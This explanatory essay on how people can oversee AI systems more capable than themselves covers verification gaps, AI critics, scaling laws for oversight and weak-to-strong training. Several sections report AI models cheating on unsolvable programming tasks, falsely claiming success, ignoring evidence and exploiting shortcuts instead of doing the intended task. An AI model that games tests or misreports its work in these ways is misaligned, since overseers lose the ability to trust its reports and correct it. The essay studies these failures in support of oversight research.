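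Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had considered about as unlikely as move 37. AlphaGo replied with several strange moves that were blunders, and it lost. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have been wrong this time. Observers couldn't tell from a move's strangeness whether it was good, but in Go the result of the game provides a check within hours.

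Even a long winning record can hide a weakness. KataGo, a later Go program, plays better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent exploited KataGo's failure to detect danger to groups of stones that form a ring, a weakness that ordinary games had hardly ever tested.

An overseer may also be able to learn from the system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games.

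Four leading grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better the second time. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The method also depends on AlphaZero being so strong that the researchers could treat its choices as correct. A student learning a new scientific theory from an AI system might learn the system's mistakes as readily as its insights.

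In AI research, models can now choose experiments better than many of the people who would supervise them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model or human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent wrote everyone's code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

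The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A supervisor who blocked every experiment that seemed unpromising would probably lose some of this advantage.

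But the models won with ideas that people could follow. The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions from 18 models, or in the experts' submissions. The strongest experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. They measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A supervisor could therefore improve the work by asking for repeats, even without knowing which experiment to try next.

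### Is checking easier than producing?

How far such supervision can go depends on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and checking it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but can much more easily confirm a possible bug that an AI model points out.

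Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. For example, it is easier to review a paper than to write one. He makes this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), replying to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to safety research. Christiano also thinks that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before they face a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

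John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replies that people draw this lesson from problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition, so they aren't evidence that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, so checking whether an arbitrary program stops may be much harder than writing one that does.

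One answer is for the overseer to refuse a program that is hard to check and ask for a simpler one. That works for stopping programs because simple ones exist. It would be a bad policy for a discovery whose only known proof is hard to follow, because the overseer would wrongly reject the discovery, which is the error a capable system was supposed to prevent.

Wentworth's more practical objection is that people often don't know what to check. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows hot air out the window, which draws warm air into the house from outside. Buyers feel the cool air near the machine and give it good reviews without noticing that the incoming warm air undoes some of the cooling. Christiano thought this loss was modest and buyers were not badly misled. Software has the same problem, since a customer can see that a program runs but not that other programmers will find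 it impossible to maintain. Proving that a program has no bugs also requires stating exactly what it should do, which can be as hard as writing the program.

Christiano's claim seems right when a judge knows which properties matter and can test for each, and Wentworth's objection is strongest when the judge doesn't know what to test. The gap can also vary between reviewers of the same work, because some look harder for flaws than others, as the trial with orthopaedic reviewers suggests.

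Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, applies the question to research on making AI systems behave as people intend. He sorts this research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Whether the score improved | Making a model flatter users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
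| Conceptual research | Thought and argument | Deciding whether a safety plan covers the dangers of future systems |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling disputes in fields such as philosophy and futurism. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not on how original the idea is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

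Safety research also has no quick test of its most important result. If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may find out only after releasing it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't rely here on trial and error, which corrects mistakes in most sciences. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can test, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the rest.

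He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. Hardy reasoned the same way about Ramanujan's formulas. This inference fails if the author is much better at inventing things than the judge supposes. An overseer who can't check an AI system's argument therefore needs separate evidence about how the system behaves.

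### Tests with known answers

To collect that evidence, an overseer can set problems whose answers are known but hidden from the system. Carlsmith suggests leaving recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could try to reproduce those results using the model. If the physicists succeed, their method of supervision has worked on research they could not judge unaided. Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests in which non-experts supervise the system and experts supply the answers.

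Some tests give models programming tasks that have no solution, so the right response is to admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. These results show that judges can't rely on a model's report of success alone, even when the model may know that it has failed.

Grading against an answer key can also miss bad reasoning. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study that examined each step AI agents took in 619 chemistry reasoning tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. The study did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But an agent that reaches the right answer while ignoring its own results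 may fail on a problem where those results matter more.

Some research decisions can be checked only against human opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs. When Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. They measured this agreement against a separate pair who had not joined the conversation, so the rise doesn't just reflect people giving way to their discussion partner.

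The test used the 92 comparisons where the scores differed most, on which agreement reached 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference in 60% of them. The models may have poor judgement, but the test counted every disagreement with the researchers as a mistake, so it couldn't identify a model with better judgement than theirs.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models' skill at choosing experiments carries over to problems without a visible score. On four of their problems, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with visible scores, so the comparison may also be unfair to the models. Still, the results suggest that a good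 score on a clearly scored test may overstate how well a system will do on an open question.

### Breaking the work into parts

An overseer who can't judge a whole argument may be able to judge its parts. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), a model split complicated programs into pieces that people found easier to repair. With this help, non-experts solved 33% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast and matched experts who had no help. The programs came with tests that showed whether a repair worked.

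Dividing an evaluation into smaller parts should carry over to new work if people can judge each part reliably and know how to combine the results. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. A single step may use a concept that takes years to learn. In safety research, one part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question.

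Combining the parts is difficult too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. One reassuring result then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten independent ones have a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case all ten results will be reassuring whether or not the system is safe. The combined ratio is then:

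(0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 2

Together, the ten papers provide about as much evidence as one independent paper. A reviewer could check every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Testing the shared theory would be better than reading an eleventh paper that relies on it.

### AI critics

Leike suggested having an AI model point out possible flaws for a person to confirm. OpenAI tried this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with a model trained to criticize computer code. Reviewers preferred its criticism to a human's in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring mistake. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

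A person can often confirm a software bug by running the program, but someone who doesn't understand step 40 of an unfamiliar proof can't as easily check a critic's claim that the step is wrong. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped only when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Researchers can measure this when they have an answer key. Without one, an overseer of new work may have to assume that a critic that performed well on old problems will be as reliable on the new one.

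The assumption becomes riskier as the system grows more capable than its critics. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) had AI models supervise others in several games and measured the difference in ability on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 91%. The researchers estimated that with a gap that large, even the best chain of intermediate overseers would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only 10% when looking for a flaw hidden in code.

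Critics are still useful when a mistake is easy to confirm once pointed out. A critic could have searched for many of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in their audit, and an editor could have checked each one in a minute. But if a critic finds nothing wrong, an overseer learns little unless they know how often the critic misses mistakes in that kind of work.

### Training strong models with weak teachers

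Perhaps a capable model can learn the right behaviour from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Researchers study this by letting a small AI model play the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. They then measure how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

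Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this training. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their results, recovered 0.97 in five days. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

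The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On programming problems, they grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues could discover these shortcuts because they knew what the experiment was meant to test and could inspect the agents' methods.

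When the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new subjects, the best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's ordinary training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge, so this attempt doesn't rule out the method at that scale.

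A later project had more success on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced them significantly, and they also worked on a larger model and on tests unlike those used to develop them. But public tests already measure all ten behaviours, so the agents could see whether they were making progress.

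In both projects, the agents improved their methods by consulting a score, and in the weak-to-strong experiment that score came from correct labels. No such labels exist for a question that nobody can answer. Carlsmith proposes training a model on easy physics problems, testing whether it also does well on harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. This is reasonable if the model has learned to solve physics problems, but it may instead have learned to produce answers that its examiners accept. Both kinds of model will get the same marks as long as the examiners can recognize every mistake.
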